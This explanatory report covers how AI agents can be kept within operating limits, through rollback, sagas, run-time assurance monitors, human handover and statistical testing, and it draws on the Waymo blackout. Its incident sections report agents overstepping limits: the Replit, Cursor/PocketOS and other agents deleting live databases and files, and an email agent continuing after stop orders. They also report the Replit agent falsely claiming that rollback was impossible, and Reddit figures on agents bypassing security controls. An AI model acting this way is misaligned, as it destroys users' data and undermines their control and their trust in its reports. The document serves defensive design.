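A **checkpoint** is a saved state to which the software can return. Restoring one is risky if it includes only the agent's state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what the agent believes from what it has changed in the world. If the harness returns the refund agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, the agent loses its record of the payment, but the customer still has the money. The shop therefore needs a separate record of payments that the rollback doesn't erase.

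Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring the world exactly:

- Someone recorded the complete earlier state.
- The agent can write that state back with its existing permissions, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A note on an order can meet all three conditions. An email to a customer doesn't meet the last one, and neither does a refund once the money has reached the customer's account.

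Restoring a file to exactly how it was before an agent's edit can erase what somebody else wrote in it afterwards, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. A procedure that compared the versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

They also sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 were in the least reversible class. The classification is only a draft. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might have noticed a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the deployment as well as the tool.

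Where restoration is impossible, the agent may be able to compensate. In a **saga**, a pattern from database research, developers split a long transaction into small steps and pair each with an action that makes up for it. For a refund, the pairs could be:

1. Reserve 60 euros of the daily allowance. To undo this, release the reservation.
2. Record that a payment is about to start. To undo this, mark the entry as cancelled.
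3. Pay the customer. To compensate, ask her to return the money or deduct it from a later refund.
4. Tell the customer. To compensate, send a correction.

If something fails, the software works backwards through the completed steps. Step 2 creates a record before the money moves, so if the agent stops after step 3, the record shows that somebody should check with the provider.

Systems differ in how they choose the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find that action and its inputs, since the model may invent either. RAC instead uses a log of the agent's actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and reverts them in bounded groups. For a shop with four known steps, a developer's fixed list of compensating actions is safer than letting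 a model improvise them.

Compensation can also exceed the agent's authority. Taking 60 euros back from a customer is a new financial action, and *Agent libOS* (2026) would require separate authorisation for it. This matters for few systems so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Why the trigger must lie inside the limit

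All these responses take time, money or permissions, so the agent has to begin them while it still has enough of each. Brettin and colleagues propose ending a vehicle's ODD where the vehicle can still stop safely. By the same reasoning, an agent's trigger has to be set before its limit, with enough margin to cover whatever is already under way.

The shop's daily cap is 2,000 euros. Suppose up to ten refunds can be in progress at once, each of up to 100 euros, and a refund enters the day's total only when the agent records it. The recorded total may then lag behind the true one by as much as 1,000 euros, so new refunds have to stop at:

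2,000 − 10 × 100 = 1,000 euros

This margin can stop refunds earlier than necessary. If the ten refunds in progress turn out to be 30 euros each, the shop stops issuing refunds for the day after paying 1,300 euros, with 700 euros of its allowance unused.

Reserving each amount before payment removes most of the margin. With 1,000 euros recorded and ten refunds of 30 euros in progress, the gate counts 1,300 euros and can still approve another 700. The remaining margin is any amount left at the end of the day that is too small for the next refund, plus any reservations whose outcome is still unknown.

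Time limits need a margin too. If an agent may run for 60 minutes and needs five to restore the files it has changed, it has to stop new work after 55. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this idea to cars by checking whether a command would leave enough of the remaining budget to complete the mission. An agent's harness could make the same check before each step and include the time needed to restore files.

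A margin doesn't help when an operating condition fails without warning, such as when a database stops responding. The fallback then has to work after the agent has left its ODD, and without whatever failed.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers of physical systems have a standard design for this, called **run-time assurance**. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025):

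- **A high-performance controller** does the work but comes with no guarantee of safety.
- **A safe controller** is simple and can do little more than halt or carry out basic safe operations.
- **A monitor** decides which of them is in charge.

As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It doesn't have to do the other controller's job. The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still do this, so it calculates which states the system could reach in the near future. If the safe controller couldn't recover from one of them, the monitor switches immediately.

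A language model could serve as the high-performance controller, but the choice of safe controller is less obvious. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such concepts to language-model agents an open question. A second language model would be a poor choice because it would be as hard to verify as the first and might make the same mistakes.

A short conventional program could handle recovery for the refund agent. It would accept no new cases, look up every unconfirmed payment with the provider, complete the missing records, release unused reservations and send the open cases to an employee. None of these steps requires judging whether a jug was really broken, which the program could not do. To keep recovery possible, the gate would have to block any payment without an idempotency key, because the program could not look up such a payment afterwards.

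A short program can serve as the safe controller for refunds because a refund can be unfinished in only a few ways. A coding agent interrupted while reorganising a company's servers could leave them in too many different states for a short program to repair. The closest substitute is to have the agent work on a copy, which the safe controller can simply discard. When the work can't be done on a copy, the operator may have to require small steps, each with a known way to undo it.

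The design could also let the shop replace the language model without repeating the whole safety argument, if that argument rests on the monitor and the safe controller. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions such a replacement requires.

### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over from an agent needs more than a notice that something went wrong. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a handover includes a summary of the task, its status, the next action, any blockers and the policy limits that still apply. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how such limits weaken as work passes between agents. It starts from a record of who can resolve the problem, which actions remain forbidden and which fallback is acceptable.

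For order 4417, a useful note would be: "We sent a refund of 60 euros at 17:59 and have no confirmation. Do not pay again. Look up the payment with the provider. If it went through, record it. Otherwise, ask the shift manager before you retry." A vaguer note, such as "the refund may have had a problem", leaves out the most important instruction, which is not to pay again.

An agent can often wait hours for a person to answer, while a driver has only seconds to take over, but the agent's deadline should depend on the task. If the order data expire at 18:20 and the employee needs five minutes to check a case, the agent's question has to reach the employee by 18:15.

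An agent waiting for an answer can continue with work that doesn't depend on it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a model in which one person with limited time serves many agents. Each agent keeps working in this way, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer in existing records. This limits both the agent's idle time and the demands on the person, which is useful because agents that ask also tend to overstep less.

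CHAP lets an agent attach a default to its question, which applies if nobody answers within a set time. This is convenient when the default is harmless, such as cancelling neither of two orders when the customer's message is unclear. But the default should never be an action that needs approval, because an employee's absence would then count as approval. For a 140-euro refund that needs approval, the default should be to keep the case open and tell the customer that it will take longer.

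A handover can also fail after someone has accepted it. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote driver, who then loses the connection. The car's own system cannot safely take over because it is still outside its ODD. A similar gap arises when an employee accepts an injury claim and then falls ill. The agent must not simply resume the case, so the shop needs a second person or a program that can hold it safely.

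An agent that stops at a boundary also needs rules for resuming. In the test scenarios of *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an interrupted agent may save its state and report, but it must wait for explicit permission before it changes anything. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete tool call while an approver decides and then runs exactly that call, so the agent cannot alter details such as the amount of a refund. However, circumstances can change before approval. If an employee approves a refund at 9:00 that the agent proposed at 17:59 the day before, the order data are 15 hours old and a colleague may already have paid. The gate should therefore check every condition again before it releases the call.

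### When a whole fleet reaches its boundary

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could therefore handle the junctions, but there were too few staff to respond to their requests.

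According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 17:00, the cars began sending staff far more requests for confirmation than usual. The cars wait until staff respond, so some stood still at junctions where the signals were out and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55 and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

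Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The county's transportation authority later wrote in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo adds that traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops.

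According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city found at least four. Most of the reports came between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended the service, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets.

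Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune (2025) and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking one another. Each car's decision to wait was reasonable by itself, but a plan that treats every car separately cannot determine which one has to move first.

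Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that a Waymo manager told a city hearing that cars in a marked region do not need to send requests about dark signals. This reduces the staff's workload, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions, so safety depends on how well the cars handle dark signals on their own.

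The shop could have the same problem. Suppose the courier's tracking system fails, and the refund agent has to ask an employee about every case. At 500 requests in an eight-hour day, about 62 questions arrive each hour. An employee who needs three minutes for each can answer 20 an hour. After two hours, about 85 questions are waiting, and a new one will wait more than four hours.

The shop has to monitor the length of the queue and treat it as a condition of the ODD, because if each question had its own deadline, nearly all of them would expire. When more than, say, ten questions are waiting, the software should stop opening new cases and tell customers about the delay, while the agent finishes the payments it has already begun. The employee also needs a way to settle all cases with the same cause in a single answer, for example by allowing refunds of up to 20 euros without tracking data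 until the courier's system is back.

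## Documented cases of systems acting beyond their scope

Researchers design experiments on overreach to tempt agents into exceeding their scope. Incidents from ordinary use show which safeguards operators leave out, but the evidence is weaker because most accounts come from a harmed customer or a company defending its product. Of the cases below, only the one against Air Canada went before a tribunal.

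### Chatbots that answered wrongly or left their subject

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied within a week of the first booking, and did not get the refund.

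In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers rejected this argument, reasoning that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website and that customers need not check one part of the site against another.

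Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it is unknown whether a language model invented the 90-day rule or, for example, an employee wrote the wrong text. Either way, the question was within the chatbot's scope, and only the answer went beyond what the airline allowed. A gate on tool calls would have had nothing to block. The airline needed to check replies against its own policy page. In practice, that check came from the customer, Moffatt, who emailed a screenshot in February 2023. An employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

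The refund agent could cause the same trouble by promising a customer 140 euros. The payment tool would block the payment, but a court might hold the shop to the promise.

Other chatbots have gone off topic. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery company DPD could not get help with a missing parcel from the company's chatbot, then got it to swear and write a poem about how useless the chatbot was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. The harm was limited to embarrassment. A working topic filter would probably have caught the request for a poem.

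### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

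Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The details of the instructions come from Lemkin and his company, SaaStr, whose account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, lists eleven warnings in capital letters.

More warnings would hardly have helped, because an agent working on a draft could access the live records. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production. SaaStr accepts some of the blame, since nobody there had imagined that drafts and live records shared a database.

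When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent falsely told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked in a post quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a more sceptical article, quotes a description of the rollback function that explicitly includes database changes. Lemkin got the data back but lost about 100 hours of work, according to Heise.

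If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, a recoverable loss would have become permanent. An operator therefore needs to know the recovery options from a source other than the agent.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback, and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would have prevented this deletion however the agent interpreted the freeze. The planning mode makes the freeze a software setting.

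### An instruction lost and a stop command without effect

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an agent called OpenClaw to sort email. For weeks it worked well on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

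Yue wrote, in posts that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that the main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the compacted version no longer contained her instruction. This fits the experiments on lost instructions, but it is Yue's diagnosis and not the result of an investigation.

If she is right, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction.

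Yue noticed the deletion but could not stop it from her phone. Her screenshots show that she asked the agent at 18:00 what it was doing and ordered it to stop three times over the next three minutes, the last time in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent, which stopped only when she killed all the processes there, according to a message she sent it that is quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

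The screenshots don't establish why her orders had no effect. The harness may have held them until the current work finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. A control on the phone that ended the process directly would have worked in either case.

Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise is only text in the context, so a later compaction can remove it, just as an earlier one removed the instruction.

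### A token with more access than its purpose required

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

The coding agent, made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume, which held the production database and its backups, was deleted in nine seconds.

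The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms had no bookings on record. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Accounts of the token differ:

- Crane writes that PocketOS created it only to add and remove web domains, that Railway gave no warning of its wider powers, and that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource.
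- Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token had the broadest access possible and that the set-up process did not make this obvious. But it lists narrower tokens that already existed, including ones for a single project or environment.
- Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a later retelling, has the agent find a key for Amazon's cloud service. This is almost certainly wrong, because both first-hand accounts reproduce the same command, addressed to Railway.

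Railway is the more reliable source on whether its product offered narrower tokens, but a narrower token might not have saved the database. The tokens Railway lists differ in which part of an account they can access. Only a separate login method for outside applications offers finer permissions. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live volume. To prevent that, PocketOS would have needed a token that could only change domains, which is what Crane now demands.

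PocketOS also had written limits on what the agent could do. Crane writes that both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own rules were in force, and treats the agent's later reply as a confession that it broke them. However, the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code. Deleting a storage volume clearly violates the purpose of that rule but not its wording.

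The reply is also weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since the model wrote it only after Crane asked why it had deleted the data. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked, which is at least plausible.

Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, who says the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes the firms' loss of access as temporary. Accounts that rely only on Crane's first post overstate the lasting damage.

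Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions requested through its API took effect immediately. The company has since extended the 48-hour window to API requests. Agents mostly use APIs, so a safeguard that exists only on a website does not cover most of their deletions.

### Live data mistaken for disposable data

The developer of a small website had a different problem on 28 July 2026, the date in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). He or she had connected Claude Opus 5 to the site's live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The account rests on the developer's posts on Reddit, which Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, summarises in detail:

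1. The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of databases. To work out the differences between two versions, Prisma can replay old changes in a scratch copy known as a shadow database.
2. Prisma always empties the shadow database first. The agent gave it the address of the live database.
3. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of files. Two tables that those files did not mention vanished completely.
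4. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

In this case the developer had authorised the agent to change the live database, though obviously not to empty it, and the agent did not override an order to wait. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), writing for the company behind Prisma, blames the tools more than the agents for such losses. Prisma wiped whichever database was set as the shadow database without asking, and only its documentation warned against entering the live database's address there. The latest version has no shadow database.

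Madden has a new version to promote, but the diagnosis is sound. A program that compared the address with the live database's would have caught the mistake before anything happened. Madden also concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that holds the live database's credentials, because the agent can open its own connection.

Another developer lost 48,218 working files to a similar confusion, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a September report that also relies on the developer's word. He had told Claude Code to make copies, test its corrections on them and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links to folders with original files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted what it found there, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. Ten earlier tasks of the same kind had gone well.

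This developer did state the limit, but the agent was wrong about which files it covered. If the agent's account had been limited to reading the originals, the error would have had no effect.

In March 2026, an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours (TechRepublic, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). More recently, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Agents at AI laboratories also reached outside systems during tests in 2026.

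### Sorting the cases by what was missing

| Case | Stated limit | Enforced limit | Detection before the damage | A safe way to stop or undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | On the policy page, but contradicted in the reply | Missing for replies | Missing | Staff could correct the text, once they knew |
| Replit | Present | Missing | Missing | Rollback worked, although the agent denied it |
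| OpenClaw | Present at first, then probably lost | Missing | Missing, though Yue noticed during the deletion | Missing on the phone |
| PocketOS | Present, but loosely worded | Missing | Missing | Missing for requests from programs |
| Website database | No known ban on resets | Missing | Missing | Partial backups |
| Linked folders | Present | Missing | Missing | Missing for much of the data |

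Operators were less likely to omit a stated limit than any other safeguard in the table. Four of the five people who lost data to an agent had rules against destructive or unapproved changes. The column for enforced limits is unsurprising, because an incident in which such a limit held would seldom reach the news. The table therefore can't show how often enforcement works or how often stated limits are enough.

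The speed of each incident determined which of the other safeguards could have helped. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to press a stop button, so only a delay before the deletion became final would have given people a realistic chance to intervene. Yue's agent worked through her inbox for minutes while she watched, so a working stop control would have saved many of her emails.

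The operators could have prevented three of the losses by keeping live credentials out of the agent's environment. At Replit, at PocketOS and on the small website, an agent doing development work could reach live data. Without live credentials, the same mistakes would have destroyed test data instead. This would have been less convenient for the website's developer, since someone would have had to apply every repair to the live site by hand.

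Yue could not have used that solution, because the agent needed her real inbox to be useful. She could have let the agent read and label emails but not delete them, if her email service offered that option. Air Canada's chatbot needed neither measure, because it had no access to anything it could damage.

### How often users report such failures

For a wider view, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched them for failures of delegation, in which an agent carried out a task in a way that its user did not expect. It found 4,367 posts that described at least one. Some described several, which gave 6,623 reported failures in total. These categories concern limits most directly:

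| Reported failure | Number | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| It widened the scope of the task without a request | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It bypassed or disabled a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| It asked for permission that it did not need | 81 | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of reported failures, not of tasks. The 7.5% figure therefore doesn't show how often agents widen the scope of their jobs, and nobody knows how many jobs lay behind these posts. People are also probably more likely to post about an agent that deletes a folder than one that asks a needless question, which alone could explain much of the difference between the last row and the third. Most of the posts came from communities about coding or running models at home. In a check against human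 readers, about 95% of the search's labels were right, but it missed roughly a third of the failures.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents to test how well such reports reflect experience. Each participant rated five of the 23 kinds of failure. How often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how often participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). Five of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls had experienced this failure, although it makes up barely 1% of the Reddit reports. With so few people per category, the survey's figures are also rough.

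Participants also expected the most serious failures, such as bypassing a control or taking a consequential step without asking, to be the hardest to notice. Published cases probably overrepresent deletions, because people notice a missing database within minutes, while an agent quietly reading a private folder may never appear in any collection of incidents.

Rewording the instructions was the most common long-term remedy participants proposed after a failure, at 36%. They proposed changing an agent's permissions more often when the failure concerned its authority. But people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose new permissions than people who had experienced one, who tended to rewrite the instructions or check the work by hand. Rewriting an instruction is much quicker than restricting access, which can mean rearranging a whole project, but in Lemkin's case instructions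 had already failed eleven times.

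## Testing an envelope and widening it

Summer Yue's email agent worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but this was almost no evidence of how it would handle her large one. An operator who wants an agent to act alone needs evidence from the whole envelope, and the kind of evidence needed depends on the kind of limit.

### What the tests have to cover

For the refund agent, the shop would test these things differently:

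- **Enforced limits.** The 100-euro cap is a few lines of code. A tester requests refunds of 100 and 101 euros by every route to the payment provider. Ordinary code gives the same answer each time, so a few attempts are enough if the tester has found every route.
- **Decisions left to the model.** An agent may pass one injury claim to a colleague and miss the next. Only many runs can show how often it fails.
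- **Leaving the ODD.** The tester takes everyone off the duty roster, lets the order data go stale or disconnects the database halfway through a payment. The agent should stop without losing track of any money, and an employee should be able to take over.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing an agent's whole workflow in conditions close to real use. In one of its cases, the consultancy Knovel checked whether a property company's agent kept data from unauthorized users. Knovel's testers combined seven user accounts with four business domains. They tried to reach forbidden data indirectly over several messages, for example by using an account cleared only for property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. A single direct question would have been a weaker test, because an agent can refuse it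 and still leak the answer later.

### Sampling the domain

Testing also has to cover combinations of conditions. If the shop sorts requests by 27 countries, six reasons for a refund, four ranges of amount and three ages of data, it has 1,944 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by choosing a set of cases that includes every pair of values at least once. That takes at least 162 cases here, because there are 162 pairs of country and reason and each case covers only one of them.

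Such a set is good for finding faults but is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail in service, because it gives rare combinations about as much weight as common ones. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7%.

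Wiesbrock's remedy is a **probabilistically extended ontology**, a structured description of the ODD that includes how often each situation occurs. For the refund agent, the shop would build and use one like this:

1. List the features of a request, such as product, reason and amount, and divide each into classes.
2. Enter how common each class is overall. Perhaps 10% of requests concern ceramics and 30% concern breakages.
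3. State which features depend on each other. Breakages are more common among ceramics than among books.
4. Let software work out a probability for every combination. Nobody has to fill in thousands of conditional probabilities by hand.
5. Draw test cases at random with these probabilities, and turn each into a concrete order and message.

Each class should be narrow enough that the agent is about equally likely to fail on any case in it. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can achieve this systematically in practice, but argues that even a rough model is better than none.

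If the shop already has results from the 162 combinatorial cases, it can also use the model to weight them by how often each class occurs. The weighted result is less certain if a few cases have most of the weight, and weighting can't make up for a class with no tests.

Wiesbrock demonstrated the modelling on automatic trains, with simulated tracks, signals and weather, but has not yet compared it with conventional methods on a concrete AI system. For a shop with good records, a random sample of last year's requests would be simpler and probably more accurate. The model would be more useful before the shop enters a new country, where it has no records. Even then, the shop would have to guess some frequencies, such as how many customers lie.

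But a representative sample contains few rare cases. If one request in 1,000 mentions an injury, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. Averages can also hide a failure that affects one group. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train may fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. If dark-skinned and light-skinned people are equally common, a system that misses two in 100 million dark-skinned people and almost no light-skinned people has an average close to that limit. Wiesbrock therefore tests each group against the limit separately. The shop should likewise test injury claims separately, using a sample that contains only those claims.

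### What a clean result proves

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 independent test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1%, the probability of such a result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, so the test rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. It does not rule out lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still compatible with *n* clean runs is 3/*n*:

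| Clean runs | Highest compatible rate | Violations a day with 10,000 tasks | With the refund agent's 500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1 every two days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1 every 20 days |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or even zero. But if an operator runs 10,000 tasks a day and approves an agent after 300 clean runs, the operator cannot statistically rule out 100 violations a day.

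Demanding a perfect score in a small test also rejects good agents. An agent with a violation rate of 0.5% would pass the 300-run test only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the number of runs needed to distinguish an acceptable rate *p* from an unacceptable rate *p₀*:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here α is the accepted risk of rejecting a good agent, β is the accepted risk of approving a bad one, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. With *p* = 0.5%, *p₀* = 1% and both risks at 5%, the shop needs about 3,100 runs and can approve the agent if it finds no more than 22 violations. That limit might be reasonable when a violation is a badly worded reply, but it is unacceptable when a violation is a deleted database. This is one more reason to put such actions behind a gate.

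The shop must also fix the number of runs in advance and count every attempt. If it makes small changes to the prompt and repeats the 300-run test until one test shows no violations, an agent that still violates its limits in 1% of runs has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

### When the bound does not apply

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as the real ones. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 runs, but agents' failures often cluster on particular tasks, as they did in AuthorizationBench. In the extreme case, where an agent either always or never fails a given task, the test gives only 30 independent results, and the highest failure rate compatible with them is about 9.5% instead of 1%.

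A different mix of requests can be just as misleading. Suppose the refund agent breaks a limit in 0.1% of routine cases and in 20% of cases where a customer disputes a refusal. The shop's 300 tests include only three disputes, so the agent has a 38% chance of a clean result. If disputes make up 10% of real requests, the true violation rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

This is twice the supposed maximum, or about ten violations a day. More tests with the same mix would narrow the estimate around the wrong figure.

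Customers can also change the mix of requests once the agent is running. If someone discovers a story that reliably gets refunds and posts it online, a case that was rare in testing may become common within days. A sample of earlier requests can't put a limit on how common it will become, so the daily cap is still needed after a successful test.

### Widening in stages

Since no test reproduces real use exactly, the shop should let the agent's permissions grow with evidence from actual requests:

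1. **Observation only.** The agent proposes a decision on each request, and employees decide without seeing the proposal. At 500 requests a day, the shop has 3,000 comparisons after six days, at no risk to its money.
2. **A small share.** The agent handles a random 5% of requests by itself, with a cap of 20 euros per refund. Staff check every case afterwards. At 25 requests a day, 300 cases take 12 days.
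3. **A larger share, then higher amounts.** The shop changes one of these at a time, so that it can tell what caused any new failures.

Observation takes little effort but leaves out the consequences of the agent's actions, such as a payment that times out or a customer who argues with a refusal. The second stage covers these events, but good results with 20-euro refunds are only weak evidence about 90-euro refunds, which may attract more fraud. The agent can keep observing larger refunds while it handles smaller ones, so the shop has some evidence about the larger ones before it raises the cap.

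IMDA recommends controlling which users, tools and connected systems a rollout includes. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, did this with two coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to external tool servers. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, built a controlled way to connect to approved servers and had testers attack it. The next phase admits developers from other agencies, followed by outside contractors. GovTech's own developers get the new connections first, so the least experienced users do not start with the widest access.

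Some actions may never reach the last stage. Dayos, an automation company, told IMDA that its support agent resolves about 60% of internal IT tickets by itself, mostly simple and reversible ones such as password resets. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, though Dayos will reconsider this as safeguards improve.

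Robotaxi operators extend their areas in a similar way. Waymo usually drives in a new city with specialists behind the wheel, then carries its own employees without a driver, and only later opens the service to the public. It treated motorways as a separate step, even in cities where it already operated. A new district still has lanes, junctions and pedestrians, so much of the earlier evidence applies there. The refund agent's earlier evidence may be less useful in a new country, where the language and consumer law may both be different. Waymo also needs permits from state regulators in California, whereas the shop can widen its agent's envelope without anyone's permission.

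An envelope can also widen without any change to the map. In the San Francisco power cut, the fleet had outgrown the staff who answered its requests. The shop should therefore treat a large rise in the number of requests as another stage, even if each request looks the same as before.

### What ends an approval

An approval applies to the system that the shop tested. These changes should end it, at least in part:

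| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer hold | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Any decision left to the model may change | Return to observation and repeat those tests |
| A new tool | The agent can do more, perhaps by a route around the gate | Test every route to a payment again |
| Changed data | The same field may have a new meaning, such as dispatch date instead of delivery date | Repeat the tests that use those data |
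| A new group of users | They may have different problems, languages or tricks | Observe a sample of their requests first |

Tests of the gate remain valid when the model changes, as long as the gate and the routes to it stay the same. This makes enforced limits easier to maintain as well as more reliable.

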